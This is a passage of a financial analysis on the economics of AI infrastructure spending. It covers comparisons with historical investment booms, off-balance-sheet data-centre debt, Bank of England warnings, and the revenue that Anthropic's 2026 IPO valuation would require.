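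Growing five- or six-fold in four years means growing by 50% to 57% a year, well below either company's growth so far. But growth usually slows as companies get bigger. Spending by Ramp's business customers rose only 1.65% in October, or 22% a year, and at that pace it would slightly more than double by the end of 2030. This is weak evidence, because it covers one month at one payment company, just after large price cuts. But the price cuts are themselves a problem for the estimates, since a supplier whose prices fall by half has to sell twice as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

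Companies can also spend less than forecasters expect. The $13.1 trillion is the revenue needed if the six companies build everything in the forecasts. If sales disappoint, they can cancel much of what they haven't started, but that wouldn't recover the $1.2 trillion they have already spent.

Bernstein and Cummings expect somebody to make trillions of dollars from AI eventually, but they question the timing. In 1900, electricity supplied only 5% of mechanical power, and it took another 30 years to reach 80%. Railway investors in the 1840s also had to wait, but their track was still there when the traffic came, whereas a chip bought in 2026 will be nearly worthless by 2032. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs also found AI revenue too low for the cloud companies to break even, but that Goldman is more optimistic that they will eventually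 earn a return.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter ask what managers must believe to spend this much. In their economic model, the investment forecasters expect up to 2027 makes sense if a boom would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. They warn that the companies risk bankruptcy unless expected profits grow to match the spending.

### Larger than the railways

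Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6% of GDP a year. Peck's report for Axios on 30 September 2026 compared this projection with earlier American investment booms. 许's article *史上最大投资潮*, on a Chinese financial news site, gives Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for those booms.

| American boom | Average yearly investment, share of GDP |
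|---|---|
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% |
| Railways, 1870–1890 | 2.2% |
| Interstate highways | 1.1% |
| Internet and fibre | 1.1% |
| Canals | 0.66% |
| Electrification | 0.5% |

The AI figure is a forecast, mostly of spending that hasn't happened yet. Even if the economy grew by 4% a year after inflation, the share would still be about 3%. The railway figure is an average over 20 years, so spending in peak years was higher. In Britain, investors put 7.3% of GDP into railways in 1847.

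The comparison understates how quickly companies must earn back what they spend on AI. About two-thirds of the money goes on computing equipment, so they would spend about 2.4% of GDP a year, more than the whole railway boom, on machines that earn money for perhaps five or six years.

### Who is lending the money?

Until recently the largest technology companies could pay for their data centres out of their earnings. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that five of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together invested over $400 billion in 2025, up from about $97 billion five years earlier. He expects the total to pass $800 billion in 2026, which would for the first time exceed the cash their operations bring in.

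Some of the borrowing doesn't appear in these companies' accounts. Meta arranged for outside investors to own most of Hyperion, its $30 billion data centre, and a separate company borrowed $27 billion to pay for it. Meta rents the building on a series of four-year leases. If it doesn't renew, it may have to compensate the owners for a fall in the building's value, but accounting rules let it leave both the rent and this possible compensation off its balance sheet for now. Brown reports that this arrangement will cost Meta more than $5 billion in extra interest.

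With $27 billion of debt on $30 billion of property, a 10% fall in value would wipe out the owners' stake, and any further fall would hit the lenders. According to 许, companies have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through such structures, and banks hold about half of it. Van Nieuwerburgh does not call this a bubble or a danger to the whole financial system, but he expects companies to eventually build too much and prices to collapse.

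The Bank of England warned in late November 2026 that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the global financial system, as Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. The Bank called the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said the largest cloud companies were on course to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year.

Late revenue is more dangerous for a company with debt, because lenders, unlike shareholders, can force a sale. The model companies have so far borrowed little and have raised most of their money by selling shares. Those without long contracts might even benefit if many data-centre owners failed, since buyers who bought the chips cheaply could rent them out for less.

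### What Anthropic's share price needs

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each in November 2026, raising roughly $81 billion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion.

A buyer at that price needs Anthropic to produce a great deal of free cash flow, the cash left after running costs, tax and new investment. PitchBook uses a required return of 12% a year for a company this risky, and assumes that cash flow eventually grows by 3% a year. On those terms:

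1. If Anthropic pays no dividends before then, it has to be worth $1.5 trillion × 1.12⁴ = $2.36 trillion at the end of 2030.
2. From then on, buyers get 3% a year from growth, so the other 9% has to come in cash. That is 9% of $2.36 trillion, or $212 billion in 2031.
3. PitchBook expects a mature Anthropic to turn 30% to 35% of its revenue into free cash flow, so it would need revenue of about $610 billion to $710 billion.

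That is roughly eight times Anthropic's annualized revenue at the end of October 2026, and reaching it would take growth of about 55% a year. It is also 20% to 30% of all the additional AI revenue in Williams's comparison.

The answer depends heavily on the return that buyers want:

| Required return | Free cash flow needed in 2031 | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $154 billion | $440–510 billion |
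| 12% | $212 billion | $610–710 billion |
| 15% | $315 billion | $900 billion–$1.05 trillion |

At 12%, each extra $100 billion in the company's price raises the cash it needs by about $14 billion. An investor who bought at the first day's closing price of just over $97 needs 17% more than one who paid $83.

Nvidia was earning about $245 billion a year after tax in autumn 2026, so a technology company can make this much money. But in June PitchBook valued Anthropic at $550 billion to $875 billion in its central case, and at $1.15 trillion to $1.65 trillion only if everything went well. The listing price is near the top of that optimistic range. Anthropic's revenue has grown since June, and buyers in November paid about 19 times annualized revenue, slightly less than the 20.5 times private investors paid in June.

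PitchBook expected Anthropic to spend 56 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. Anthropic spent only 48 cents, but the figure rose to 58 cents in the third quarter, which PitchBook had said would be the real test of the company's costs.

### A good company at too high a price

Anthropic could earn well over its cost of capital and still disappoint the people who bought its shares in November. Suppose that by the end of 2030 it has invested $500 billion, owns all its computers, has no debt and makes $75 billion a year after tax, a 15% return on invested capital. If its capital costs 10%, its economic profit is $25 billion a year, and it would be a far better business than any airline.

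To grow by 3% a year, it has to reinvest 3% of its capital, or $15 billion, which leaves $60 billion of free cash flow. At a required return of 10%, the company is worth:

$60 billion / (10% − 3%) = $857 billion

That is $357 billion more than the money invested in the business, so the business has created a lot of value. But someone who bought shares at a $1.5 trillion valuation has lost 43% in four years, even if Anthropic paid for all its growth out of its own profits and issued no new shares.

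Someone who invested when Anthropic was worth $100 billion would have made more than eight times their money on the same results. Most of the value the company created would have gone to its founders, staff and early investors, who owned it before the price reflected what it might become.
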